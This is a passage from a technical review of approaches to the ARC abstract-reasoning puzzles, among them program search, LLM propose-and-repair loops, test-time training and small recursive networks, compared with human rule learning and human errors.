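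Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. Far stronger systems now exist. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22% on the public leaderboard for a system in which language models write and test the programs. That system ran for up to twelve hours on four graphics processors. AlexNot is therefore useful mainly for showing how much a search can do with very little computing power and no neural network.

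### Searching over edits

A program search can do more than change one part of a program at random. Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) propose in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* that people learn rules by combining a few powerful ways of revising them. They tested the idea with rules that turn one list of numbers into another.

Participants saw an input list, typed their prediction of the output and then saw the right answer. They did this 11 times for each of ten rules, with all the earlier examples still on the screen. The researchers analysed results from 389 people on 100 rules, after excluding 106 others who had rushed, given the same response too often or got fewer than ten answers right. An easy rule repeats every number, so 1, 3, 9, 7 becomes 1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7. Nearly everyone learned it within three examples.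 A harder rule outputs the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers. About half of the participants never learned it.

People averaged 52% correct across the rules, from 4% on the hardest to 87% on the easiest. Programming experience made little difference. People with none averaged 49%, and those who had studied or worked with code extensively averaged 53%.

The researchers' model, MPL, searches over metaprograms, which are programs that revise other programs. For the doubling rule, it begins with a program that simply memorises the examples. One edit splits each example into its first number and the rest of the list:

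F(1, then 3 9 7) = 1, 1, then F(3 9 7)

F(3, then 9 7) = 3, 3, then F(9 7)

Another edit compares these lines, keeps what they share and replaces what differs with variables:

F(x, then y) = x, x, then F(y)

This means writing the first number twice and then doing the same to the rest. The search didn't have to try different places for the variables, because comparing the lines showed where they differed. Memorising the examples and comparing them is enough to find the harder rule.

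MPL prefers rules that are simple and easy to reach. A metaprogram H produces a finished program H̃, and its prior combines the prior for the series of edits with the prior for the result:

P(H) ∝ √(P_edits(H) × P_program(H̃))

It then weighs this prior against how well the program fits the examples. Like AlexNot, it gives credit for partly correct outputs. The table compares it with five rival models. MPL and its closest rival, Fleet, had 500,000 search steps per example, while Enumerate, Metagol and RobustFill had ten minutes.

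| Model | Method | Learning compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| MPL | Searches over edits to programs | Similar |
| Fleet | Makes random changes to a program, mostly keeping improvements | Similar |
| Codex | A language model writes Python | About as good as the 25th percentile |
| Enumerate | Tries programs from short to long | At or below the 25th percentile |
| Metagol | Builds logical rules and drops partial ones that fail | At or below the 25th percentile |
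| RobustFill | A neural network proposes programs | At or below the 25th percentile |

Metagol took more than a billion steps per example and still did worse than three-quarters of the participants. The difference between MPL and Fleet appeared when the researchers cut both to 5,000 steps. Fleet learned far fewer rules, while MPL kept at least 84% of its earlier learning rate and came closer to people's accuracy on individual rules. All the models except Codex used similar basic operations, and Fleet could have found any program that MPL found. MPL's advantage over Fleet came from its edits and its preference for short series of them.

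The comparison somewhat favours MPL, despite the shared operations, because the researchers chose most of the 100 rules to suit the kinds of reasoning it could use. MPL found a suitable solution in 97% of runs on rules that don't require repeating a process along the list, but in only 34% on rules that do. It had no edits suited to reversing a list, adding up its numbers or finding the largest, and it failed completely on all three, although people averaged well over 50% on each. The results support the idea that people make large, structured revisions, but they don't show that people use MPL's particular set.

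### How many candidates, and where the concepts come from

Knoop and Chollet contrast a search through millions of programs with a person, who they say sees a couple of possible solutions and checks them. People can't report every idea they reject, but the time they take roughly limits how many they can test. Rule and colleagues consider speeds from one or two candidates a second up to one every 5 milliseconds. An average H-ARC training attempt lasts a little over four minutes. A person who spent all of that time testing ideas would get through about 500 at two per second, or about 52,000 at the fastest speed, while the 2020 winner stored up to ten million pieces.

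The median time people took to answer the list problems was 14.7 seconds. Rule and colleagues estimate that people who take longer, about half a minute, might consider 30 to 60 candidate rules if they think slowly, or 3,000 to 6,000 if they think fast. MPL stayed within the range of human performance with as few as 20 steps per example. A search can therefore succeed with few candidates if it uses the examples well in forming each one. But a single MPL step can compare every line of a program, so it may involve more work than a single human guess.

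The search programs get most of their useful concepts from people. Wind created his DSL by solving ARC puzzles by hand, according to *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2022). Case and Danger based AlexNot's pattern-matchers on core knowledge, and Rule and colleagues chose MPL's edits. DreamCoder can build new operations from the ones its developers supply. *ARC-AGI 2025* notes that a language that covers every training puzzle may still lack something a hidden puzzle needs.

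People come to a puzzle with concepts they can use to work out the rule, but a program search can only build rules from the operations in its language. Someone who has never seen an ARC puzzle can tell that one shape is unlike the others, whereas PeARL's developers had to include an operation for picking it out. If the language couldn't compare shapes, a search could reject "rightmost" almost instantly but would never find "least common".

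## How do language models propose and repair rules?

A language model can express "rightmost" or "least common" in a few lines of Python without a developer supplying either as a built-in operation, because it has learned to write English and ordinary code from an enormous amount of human-written text. Its candidate rules are often wrong, so developers usually pair the model with software that runs each rule on the demonstrations and reports the errors.

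### Propose, run, repair

For b230c067, the software gives the model the three demonstrations as text, with a digit for the colour of each cell. The model might reply that the rightmost shape turns red and the others turn blue, and write a Python function that recolours a grid this way. The software runs the function on the three inputs and compares the results with the real outputs, and the first two match.

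When a function fails on a demonstration, the software sends the model a report. The report usually contains the grid that the function produced and the correct grid, and sometimes lists the cells that differ. If the function crashed, the report contains the error message. The model then writes a new version, which the software also runs. This repeats until a function reproduces every demonstration or the model runs out of tries. The software then runs the best function on the test input.

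In this arrangement, Python carries out the rule without mistakes, so the model never has to. The report also gives the model a full counterexample. The model can keep the code that splits the grid into shapes and change only the line that picks one of them, much as people keep parts of their earlier guesses when they revise them. But it can also rewrite the whole function or add an exception for the third demonstration.

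Like a program search, the loop can settle on a program that fits every demonstration but fails the test, as Nguyen and Trinh point out in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026). Many systems therefore collect several programs that fit, run them all on the test input and submit the grids that most of them agree on.

### From thousands of candidates to a few dozen

Ruocheng Wang and colleagues built an early version of the loop in *Hypothesis Search* (2023). They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 64 candidate rules in English for each puzzle, condense them to eight and turn each into Python programs. When the programs failed on the demonstrations, they gave GPT-4 the errors and had it revise the programs. The system solved 30% of 100 randomly chosen ARC puzzles, compared with 17% when GPT-4 filled in the answer grid directly. Having a person pick the most promising English rules raised the score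 only to 33%, so most failures occurred because the right rule was missing from the list or GPT-4 couldn't turn it into working code, rather than because of poor choices among the candidates.

In the same year, Linlu Qiu and colleagues tested a similar loop in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* on several kinds of puzzle, including lists of numbers and very small grids. The model proposed a few rules, the software kept the one that fitted the most examples, and the model revised it. The models were good at proposing rules as long as an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions exactly, checked them. When the researchers asked a model to apply its own rule to a new input, it often gave an answer that the rule didn't support, whereas a person who can say "the least common shape turns red" can nearly always pick out that shape.

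In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 5,000 Python programs for each puzzle. He took the 12 most promising failures, showed the model what each one had produced, and collected about 3,000 attempted repairs. He then chose the answer by majority vote among the programs that fitted the demonstrations. In the announcement that Mitchell discusses, he reported 50% accuracy on public evaluation puzzles. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time he doubled the number of programs.

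Jeremy Berman generated fewer candidates and revised the best ones. His first system, from December 2024, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a generation of Python functions for a puzzle and scored them on the demonstrations. It then gave the model the best functions, called "parents", along with their errors, and the model wrote improved versions. This repeated for several generations. Unlike AlexNot, which relies on random mutation, Berman's system prompted a model to work out what had gone wrong.

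In September 2025 Berman switched from having models write rules in Python to having them write rules in English. Some rules are easy to state but hard to program, especially the context-dependent ones in ARC-AGI-2. In the new system, xAI's Grok 4 wrote 30 sets of instructions, revised the best five separately, and then combined the strengths of several into new ones. English instructions can't be run like code, so other copies of the model had to apply each set to the demonstrations. This brought back the risk Linlu Qiu and colleagues had found, that a good rule could get a bad score because the model applied it incorrectly.

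The table gives scores on ARC-AGI-1. The last three scores are for the semi-private puzzles, so they are easier to compare with one another than with the first.

| System | Language model | Candidates per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | 64 rules in English, cut to eight and then programmed | 30% |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | GPT-4o | About 8,000 programs | 43% |
| Berman, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Up to 500 programs | 53.6% |
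| Berman, 2025 | Grok 4 | Up to 40 sets of instructions | 79.6% |

All of these numbers are far smaller than the ten million pieces that the 2020 winner could store. Forty candidates is also within the range that Rule and colleagues considered plausible for a person thinking slowly about a list problem. But better models account for much of the improvement from row to row, and Grok 4 could try out and reject ideas before it wrote down any instructions.

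### What reasoning models changed

Grok 4 is a reasoning model, which means its developer trained it to write out long working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 was the first such model to do very well on ARC. ARC Prize published its results on 20 December 2024 and called them a breakthrough. On the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, o3-preview scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took 172 times as much computing. GPT-4o, answering directly, had scored about 5%.

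OpenAI had trained o3-preview on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, so the format wasn't new to the model. It still solved most of a hidden set of puzzles without anyone writing a loop for it. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April was a different model and scored 53% at its medium setting.

The loop had moved into the chain of thought. *ARC Prize 2025* gives extracts in which models appear to propose and check rules. QwQ 32B, a Chinese open model, suggested that each input row might appear three times in the output, then compared this with the third output row. Claude Opus 4.5 found that its current answer broke one of the puzzle's requirements and went back to consider other arrangements. These passages resemble transcripts of people thinking aloud and call for the same caution, because what a model writes may leave out part of how it reached its answer.

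A longer chain of thought gives a model more room to try out rules. Nguyen and Trinh cite the ARC Prize Foundation's tests of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with an adjustable effort setting, on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The model scored 22.8% on low effort and 42.4% on its highest. But a long chain doesn't always mean the search was hard. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 and reached the same answer.

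A model using a chain of thought has to apply each rule by writing out what the rule would do, unless it can also run code. A mistake in this step can make it reject a good rule or accept a bad one. Reasoning models make fewer of these mistakes than GPT-4 did, but developers still found it worthwhile to put them in a loop with external checks.

### Refinement loops

*ARC Prize 2025* describes such loops as the central theme of that year's progress. It defines a refinement loop as a process that repeatedly turns one program or model into a slightly better one, guided by feedback. The definition covers Berman's instructions and a system by Eric Pang that evolves Python programs and saves useful pieces for later puzzles. It also covers test-time training, which changes a network's weights and may not produce a stated rule. In SOAR, by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, the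 loop improves the model as well as the programs, because the researchers train the model on records of its own searches.

Outside companies could also build a loop around a commercial model without access to its weights. The company Poetiq built one as a harness, the software that decides what a model sees and what it can do. The ARC Prize Foundation confirmed that the harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. It also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

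*ARC Prize 2025* names two conditions for this sort of improvement. The model must already contain enough knowledge of the subject, and it must get feedback when it's wrong. Grid puzzles meet the second condition unusually well, because the demonstrations come with correct outputs and checking a program against them takes almost no computation.

ARC Prize (2025) went further in its account of the results, writing that "refinement is intelligence". The evidence from Poetiq doesn't support that strong a claim. A system that spends 38 times as much on a puzzle should do better even if it learns nothing from its errors, because it makes more attempts.

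### Finding the faulty step

An error report shows a model that its rule failed without showing which part of the rule was to blame. Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2*, try to supply that information. They have the model write its rule in Prolog, a language in which a program is a set of logical statements. Each statement has a conclusion and the conditions that are supposed to guarantee it. A Prolog rule for b230c067 might include these two:

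turns_red(S) if chosen(S)

chosen(S) if rightmost(S)

When Prolog runs the program, it proves that a shape turns red by proving that it's chosen, which it does by proving that it's rightmost. The researchers record this chain as a tree, with the final result at the top and the facts that support it at the bottom. They then apply a method that the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro published in 1982. In a tree that ends in a wrong result, a statement is faulty if all its conditions are true and its conclusion is false:

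B₁, …, Bₖ are all true, but H is false, in "H if B₁, …, Bₖ"

In the third demonstration, the real output shows that the rightmost shape isn't the chosen one. The second statement therefore has a true condition but a false conclusion, so it needs repair. The first statement's condition is false, so the model can keep that statement and look for another way to choose a shape.

Shapiro's method relied on someone who knew what the program should do and could judge each step. Here the language model judges the steps, and it can be wrong. It has solid evidence for steps whose results appear in an output grid, such as which shape turned red. For a hidden step, such as how the program grouped cells into shapes, it has to rely on its own guess about the rule it is trying to find.

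The full system runs eight copies of this process at once. Each copy receives the demonstrations in its own random order, writes a first program and then makes up to nine repairs, keeping the two programs that explain the most so far. A vote among the eight final programs selects two answers. The table gives scores on the 120 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, with two attempts allowed. In the middle column, the model received wrong outputs and error messages but no tree.

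| Model | First programs only | Repair from outputs and errors | Repair with the tree as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.03% | 49.17% | 56.67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.11% | 43.33% | 53.33% |
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | 85.00% | not tested | 98.33% |
| GPT-5.2, low effort | 8.33% | not tested | 30.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 3.75% | not tested | 5.00% |

With the tree added, Gemini 3 Flash solved nine more of the 120 puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro solved 12 more. These gains are well beyond chance variation, since repeated runs of the full system with these two models differed by only about a percentage point. GPT-5.5 solved 85% of the puzzles with its first programs, which is remarkable even on public puzzles, and repair reduced its failures from 18 to two.

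The choice of Prolog complicates the comparison because language models have seen far more Python than Prolog, and the tree may partly make up for that. The researchers tested Python on two sets of logical puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices, but not on the grid puzzles.

| Method | I-RAVEN-X | A-I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Prolog, first programs only | 34.0% | 28.2% |
| Prolog, repair from outputs and errors | 39.6% | 34.0% |
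| Prolog, repair with the tree | 88.6% | 93.6% |
| Python, first programs only | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| Python, repair from outputs and errors | 81.6% | 88.6% |

The tree scores 49 and nearly 60 points higher than Prolog with ordinary error reports, but only seven and five points higher than Python with the same kind of reports. Someone choosing a method for grid puzzles should expect a gain closer to the smaller figures.

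### The 2026 competition

The annual ARC Prize contest is a harder test of these methods than a public set, because the puzzles are hidden and computing is limited. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) set entrants a target of 85% on the private set. An entry has no internet access, so it can't call a commercial model. According to Nguyen and Trinh, it has twelve hours on four graphics processors to solve all 240 semi-private and private puzzles, an average of three minutes each.

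*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the year's results, which the ARC Prize Foundation released on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the 2025 winner. All the winning systems are open source and can run offline.

By then, the loop could involve agents, which are models that can write files, run code and act on the results over many steps. Frieder's entry used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open reasoning model, to run several agents on the same puzzle in separate workspaces, where each wrote and tested its own programs. This separation presumably kept one agent's early mistake from spreading to the others. Another agent, the refiner, then inspected their solutions and revised the candidate answers. Because the refiner worked on the output grids, a final answer might not match what any of the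 programs had produced.

The system scored 87.22% on the semi-private puzzles, which the contest uses for its public leaderboard. Nguyen and Trinh entered the same contest with the same open model and also gave it a tool for checking programs, but reached 56.67%. The two entries had the same hardware and time limit, so the gap of about 30 points came from how each team used the model.

The agents and the refiner alone do not explain the whole gap. Frieder also removed parts of the network, compressed the rest so that more agents could run at once, and sped up text generation. One of the final submissions used weights trained further by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. In *No Silver Bullets*, Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score.

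### Repair or more samples?

A loop that allows nine repairs gives the model ten chances to write a correct program, and ten independent attempts would also beat one. If a fresh program has a probability p of being right for a given puzzle, the probability that at least one of n fresh programs is right is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is one in 2,000, Greenblatt's 8,000 programs would include a correct one 98% of the time. When p is one in 100,000, that falls to 8%, and doubling the number of programs would raise it only to about 15%. Sampling on this scale therefore works well on puzzles where p is at least one in 2,000, but very badly where p is far lower.

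Suppose the first program has failed and the developer can make one more attempt. Let r be the probability that a repair of the failed program is right. If repairing the program takes as much compute as writing a new one, repair is the better choice when r is greater than p. In practice a repair takes more, because the model has to read the old program and the error report as well as the puzzle. If it takes twice as much compute, r has to be about twice p for repair to be the better choice.

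There's no guarantee that r is larger. A program that uses "rightmost" where it should use "least common" needs one change, so r should be high. A program that treats b230c067 as a puzzle about symmetry has nothing worth keeping, and showing it to the model may only lead to another program about symmetry. Qiu, Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which repeated repairs of code became less effective and models sometimes made their own work worse when they reviewed it without outside evidence.

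In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), Theo Olausson and colleagues compared repairing programs with generating new ones on ordinary programming problems, counting both against the same budget. The advantage of repair was often small, and it disappeared on some sets of problems. It grew when a stronger model or a person explained what was wrong with the code. They concluded that poor diagnosis of their own errors held back the models of the time.

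That study's models were far weaker than those of 2026, but its finding fits what Qiu, Zou and colleagues report for grid puzzles, where a better diagnosis led to more successful repairs. Their two repair conditions allowed the same number of rounds, so the extra nine and 12 puzzles solved with the tree can't come from extra attempts, although reading the trees does use more tokens. The larger gain, from first programs to repair of any kind, is not a fair test of repair, because the first programs came from a single round with eight copies, while the repair conditions allowed up to 80 programs. For Gemini 3 Flash, some of the rise from 34% to 49% would probably have happened if the model had written 80 fresh programs instead.

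The same paper has better evidence that repair helps, from an experiment with two models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 3.75% of the puzzles with its own first programs and 5% after repairing them. The researchers then gave it first programs by Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 27.92% of the puzzles before any repair. Claude's repairs raised this to 42.92%, the equivalent of 18 more puzzles. Claude probably could not have solved those 18 by writing more programs of its own, since it solved so few with eight copies and nine rounds of repair. This suggests that it could fix rules it could not have thought of. However, more programs by Gemini might have solved some of the same puzzles, and the researchers didn't try that.

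They conclude that repair is local, meaning it works when the first guess is already close to the right rule. The same limit applies to people who edit their guesses. This limit also helps explain why harnesses greatly improved the scores of models such as Gemini 3 Pro, which often came close, but raised Qwen3-Max's only from 0.83% to 2.5%.

Under the contest's limits, a team must choose between repair and fresh attempts. Nguyen and Trinh calculate that Qwen3.8-27B could generate about 21 million tokens in twelve hours, or 62,000 for each test input. One long chain of thought uses nearly all of those 62,000 tokens. When they cut the chain short and forced an answer, the answer was rarely right, so they gave every test input one long attempt before giving any a second.

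They then used some of the remaining tokens to have the model write Python code for the rule after it had answered. The software ran the code on the demonstrations, and if the code reproduced them all, its output became the second of the two permitted answers. These second answers were usually right. Together with further training on 1,036 of the model's own successful solutions, these changes raised the score from 26.81% to 44.03% on the same hardware and in the same twelve hours. Nguyen and Trinh attribute most of the gain to the new procedure and less to the training. The final score was slightly above the 42.4% that the original model achieved with no time limit.

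## Can a network solve the puzzles without stating a rule?

A neural network can produce an answer grid directly from the demonstrations. For b230c067, it receives the three demonstrations and the test input as a string of colours, and it calculates how probable each colour is for each cell of the output. The software then looks for the most probable complete grid. If the rightmost shape in that grid is red, the network may have used something like the "rightmost" rule. But it hasn't written the rule down, so nobody can test the rule on the third demonstration, where it would fail.

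Researchers call this transduction. Induction first finds a rule f that turns each demonstration's input into its output, and then applies f to the test input. A transductive network with weights θ instead gives a probability for each possible answer y:

p_θ(y | demonstrations, test input)

### One network trained both ways

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers), for each method. One copy learned to write the program for a puzzle, and another learned to write the output grid. To get enough training puzzles, they wrote Python solutions to 100 ARC puzzles, along with code to generate suitable inputs, and had a language model recombine these into 100,000 new puzzles.

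At test time, the induction model wrote thousands of programs per puzzle, and the software kept those that reproduced every demonstration. The combined system used these programs if there were any and otherwise took the transduction model's answer. The table gives scores on the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts allowed.

| Training | Induction | Transduction | Combined |
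|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 puzzles, the same for both | 11.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| Larger collection | 38.0% | 29.1% | 47.9% |
| Larger collection, plus test-time training for transduction | 38.0% | 39.3% | 54.4% |

The first row is the fairest comparison, because in the larger collection the transduction model had 100,000 extra examples without programs. There, most of the puzzles that one model solved were too hard for the other. To check whether this was due to chance, the researchers retrained both kinds of model from different random starting points. Models tended to solve the same puzzles as others of their own kind, but not the same ones as models of the other kind.

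Induction did better on puzzles that require counting, exact calculation or several concepts at once, while transduction did better on perceptual judgments, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains the first result by noting that a program carries out each step exactly, so later steps can rely on earlier ones, whereas errors accumulate when one approximation builds on another. Large grids also give a network more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each cell right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 900 cells of a 30-by-30 grid right only 41% of the time.

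Programs, by contrast, struggle with perceptual judgments. Code for "more horizontal than vertical" has to rely on a chosen measurement, which may fail on a ragged or tilted shape. A network can learn the distinction from examples without an exact definition. Li and colleagues point out that, in theory, the two methods should converge given unlimited training puzzles. The difference therefore reflects what a network learns easily from limited data rather than a fixed boundary between two kinds of puzzle.

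### Test-time training, step by step

Test-time training adjusts a network's weights on the demonstrations of the puzzle it is solving. It improved transduction's score by about ten points, as the last row of the table shows. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the method also produced the best result of the 2024 ARC Prize contest, 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A typical version has five steps.

1. **Hold out a demonstration.** The software hides the output of one demonstration and treats its input as a test input. For b230c067, this gives three practice puzzles with known answers, each with two demonstrations.
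2. **Make transformed copies.** It rotates or reflects all the grids in a practice puzzle in the same way, which gives eight orientations, and it swaps colours consistently. If the background stays the same, the other nine colours can trade places in 362,880 ways. Three demonstrations could therefore yield more than 8.7 million practice puzzles, of which the software uses a small sample.
3. **Adjust the weights.** The network predicts each hidden output, and the software changes the weights to make the right output more probable.
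4. **Predict.** The network receives all three demonstrations with the real test input, in many transformed versions, and answers each one.
5. **Vote.** The software reverses each transformation and submits the grids that come up most often.

In the third step, the software measures the error with a loss, which is large when the network gives the correct colours a low probability:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(correct colour of the cell)

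The sum runs over the cells of the hidden output. The software then calculates the gradient ∇L, which records how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The software repeats this for many practice puzzles.

The gain can be large for a small network. *arc tiny transformer models* describes a 50-million-parameter network that solved 9% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 with a single direct answer. With test-time training and 128 transformed versions of each puzzle, it reached 47.75%. The second score allowed two answers per puzzle, so the adjusted weights account for only part of the improvement.

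### How far this resembles refinement

Test-time training resembles refinement because an error leads to a change in the network, which then produces a new answer. Suppose a network tends to make the rightmost shape red in b230c067. The other two demonstrations fit that rule, so when the software hides the third demonstration's output, the network gives a high probability to the wrong shape being red. The loss is large, and the adjustment makes that answer less probable, so the third demonstration acts as a counterexample.

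A person who notices that a rule fails can replace one part of it, such as "rightmost", keep the rest, and say what changed. When a network gets an example wrong, training shifts millions of weights slightly, which makes that answer less likely but doesn't reject a hypothesis. The network may also memorize the correct output for that example without getting any better at picking the right shape in a new grid.

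In Bayesian terms, the practice changes something closer to the prior than to the posterior. The network learns what to predict when two demonstrations fit both "rightmost" and "least common", and so which rules to favour. The transformed copies also affect this preference. A quarter turn clockwise changes "rightmost" into "lowest", while "least common" stays the same in all eight orientations, so practising on rotated copies should make "least common" easier to learn than "rightmost". That helps with b230c067, but it could hurt in a puzzle where direction matters, such as one in which objects fall.

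### Networks that revise a draft

The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has only seven million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the Llama model. As *ARC Prize 2025* describes, it starts with a draft answer and improves it up to 16 times. It keeps three sets of numbers: x for the input grid, y for the current answer and z for its working. In each round, it updates the working several times and then the answer:

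z ← f(x, y, z), repeated n times

y ← f(y, z)

The same small network f does both jobs. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

An earlier network of this type, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, had two modules working at different speeds, which its designers thought was important. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize confirmed the model's score of 32% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, then changed parts of the network to see which ones mattered. An ordinary network of similar size did nearly as well as the two-module design. The loop that revises the answer made a substantial difference, especially during training, so it does more than give the network extra chances to correct a draft during the test.

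When the network answers the test input, it gets no feedback on whether its draft is wrong, and it can't compare the draft with the demonstrations because it doesn't have them. As *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains, developers turn each demonstration into a separate training example, labelled with a code for its puzzle. The code is a list of numbers that the network learns along with its weights. At test time, the code is the only information the network has about that specific puzzle besides the test input.

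A recursive network has to train on a new puzzle's demonstrations before it can attempt the test input, and the 2025 contest didn't allow enough time for the original training method. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, calculates that this method took about 750,000 adjustments, each based on 768 examples. The contest's time limit allowed about 15,000 adjustments of 384 examples, or one percent as many examples in total. McGovern instead trained the network on public puzzles beforehand and used the contest time to adapt it to the hidden ones.

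### Can a puzzle's code contain its rule?

If a network has only the code to work from, the code might amount to a rule written in numbers. Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, looked for rules in the codes of Vision ARC, a network of about 18 million parameters that treats each puzzle as an image to transform. Each puzzle's code has 512 numbers. Ordinary test-time training starts with a random code and adjusts it together with the rest of the network.

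The codes barely changed from their random starting values under that procedure. The researchers could freeze the code at random values or at zero with little loss of accuracy, because the rest of the network adapted to the puzzle without it. They then froze the network and trained only the code, which solved 17% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, even though the code is less than 0.01% of the model. In the puzzles solved this way, the frozen network could already carry out the transformation, and the code only had to select it.

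To see whether the codes reflected rules, the researchers gave the network its old training puzzles as if they were new and checked whether it arrived at a similar code. They also made a small set of puzzles with 15 known rules, such as moving a coloured cell left or enlarging it, and tried to identify each puzzle's rule from its code with a linear classifier.

| Test | Chance | Whole network trained | Only the code trained |
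|---|---|---|---|
| Original code among the five nearest | 1.3% | 6.5% | 86.25% |
| Classifier names the right rule | 6.7% | 11.3% | 100% |

The network could have solved the puzzles in the first test from memory, since it had already trained on them. The second test used new puzzles, so it is better evidence that a code can represent a rule, although the rules were very simple. In puzzles about moving a cell, the codes could represent new combinations within the range of moves the network had trained on, but not moves outside that range.

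These results cast some doubt on the idea that transduction involves no rule. A researcher can sometimes recover a rule from the code, but only by comparing that code with the codes of puzzles whose rules are known. The researchers also had to change the training to make this possible. Ordinary test-time training may store the rule elsewhere in the network, or may find no general rule.

### What small networks can do

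CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. It starts from random weights for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. It looks for the network that gives the puzzle the shortest description, applying the minimum description length idea without writing a rule in any readable language. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card.

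Other developers have focused on speed and cost. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a 150-million-parameter network that needs about 0.85 seconds per puzzle on a much more powerful processor. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, mvakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half. Unlike most such networks, it learns to predict the input grids as well as the outputs. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, the developer credits this change with greatly reducing the cost but says the explanation still needs testing.

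| Network | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Network in *arc tiny transformer models* | 50 million | 47.75% | not given |
| BDH-CQ | 150 million | 29.5% | not given |

Recursive networks progressed more slowly on ARC-AGI-2. In November 2026, *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* reported that a simplified version scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. It cites a larger related network, URM, that reached 53.8% and 16.0% after training for twice as long.

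A model with 76 million parameters did much better in the 2026 contest. Faisal reports that the model, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. NVARC, the 2025 winner, used test-time training and a network about 50 times as large, but its score on the private puzzles was lower. Small models are still far behind Frieder's agents, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using a language model that had 176 billion parameters before compression.

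### Checking an answer without a rule

When a transductive network makes the "rightmost" mistake, it submits a complete grid but no rule that the software could test on the demonstrations. Li and colleagues' induction model sometimes found no program that fitted, which showed that it had failed. Their transduction model always gave an answer, and before test-time training about seven in ten of its answers were wrong.

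A program can fit every demonstration and still be wrong. In Li and colleagues' smaller experiments, about 9% of the programs that fit were wrong. In about half of the puzzles where this happened, most of the fitting programs were right, so a majority vote would have corrected the error.

A developer could try the same check on a network by having it predict the demonstrations' outputs, but test-time training has already fitted the network to them. A network with millions of adjustable weights can reproduce the outputs from memory, so a fit is much weaker evidence for a network than for a short program. CompressARC reduces this problem by penalising long descriptions, which discourages memorising.

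The developer could instead leave one demonstration out of training and use it only as a check. That would be a fair test, but with three demonstrations the network would lose a third of its evidence. In b230c067, it might lose the most important part, because only the third demonstration rules out "rightmost".

Most systems therefore rely on the vote among transformed copies. Agreement shows that the answer doesn't depend on how the grid is turned or coloured, so voting removes many errors that appear in only some copies. But all the votes come from the same network. If it has wrongly learned to pick the shape at one particular edge, it can find the corresponding edge in every rotated copy and give the same wrong answer each time. Adding a second network, trained to tell right answers from wrong ones, did not improve the 50-million-parameter network's results.

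## Do people and machines find the same rules?

Two solvers can submit the same correct grid using different rules, because many rules give the same answer to one test input. Wrong grids are often better evidence of how a solver reached an answer. On b230c067, a correct grid could come from choosing the least common shape or from another rule that picks the same shape, but a grid with the rightmost shape in red points to a particular mistake. Ahn and colleagues argue that a good model of human reasoning has to match people's mistakes as well as their accuracy.

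### Working back from a wrong answer

LeGris and colleagues took several thousand wrong grids from H-ARC and looked for a program that would produce each one. Each search started from a correct program for that puzzle, written in ARC-DSL. Michael Hodel had already written one for each of the 400 training puzzles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them for 361 of the evaluation puzzles.

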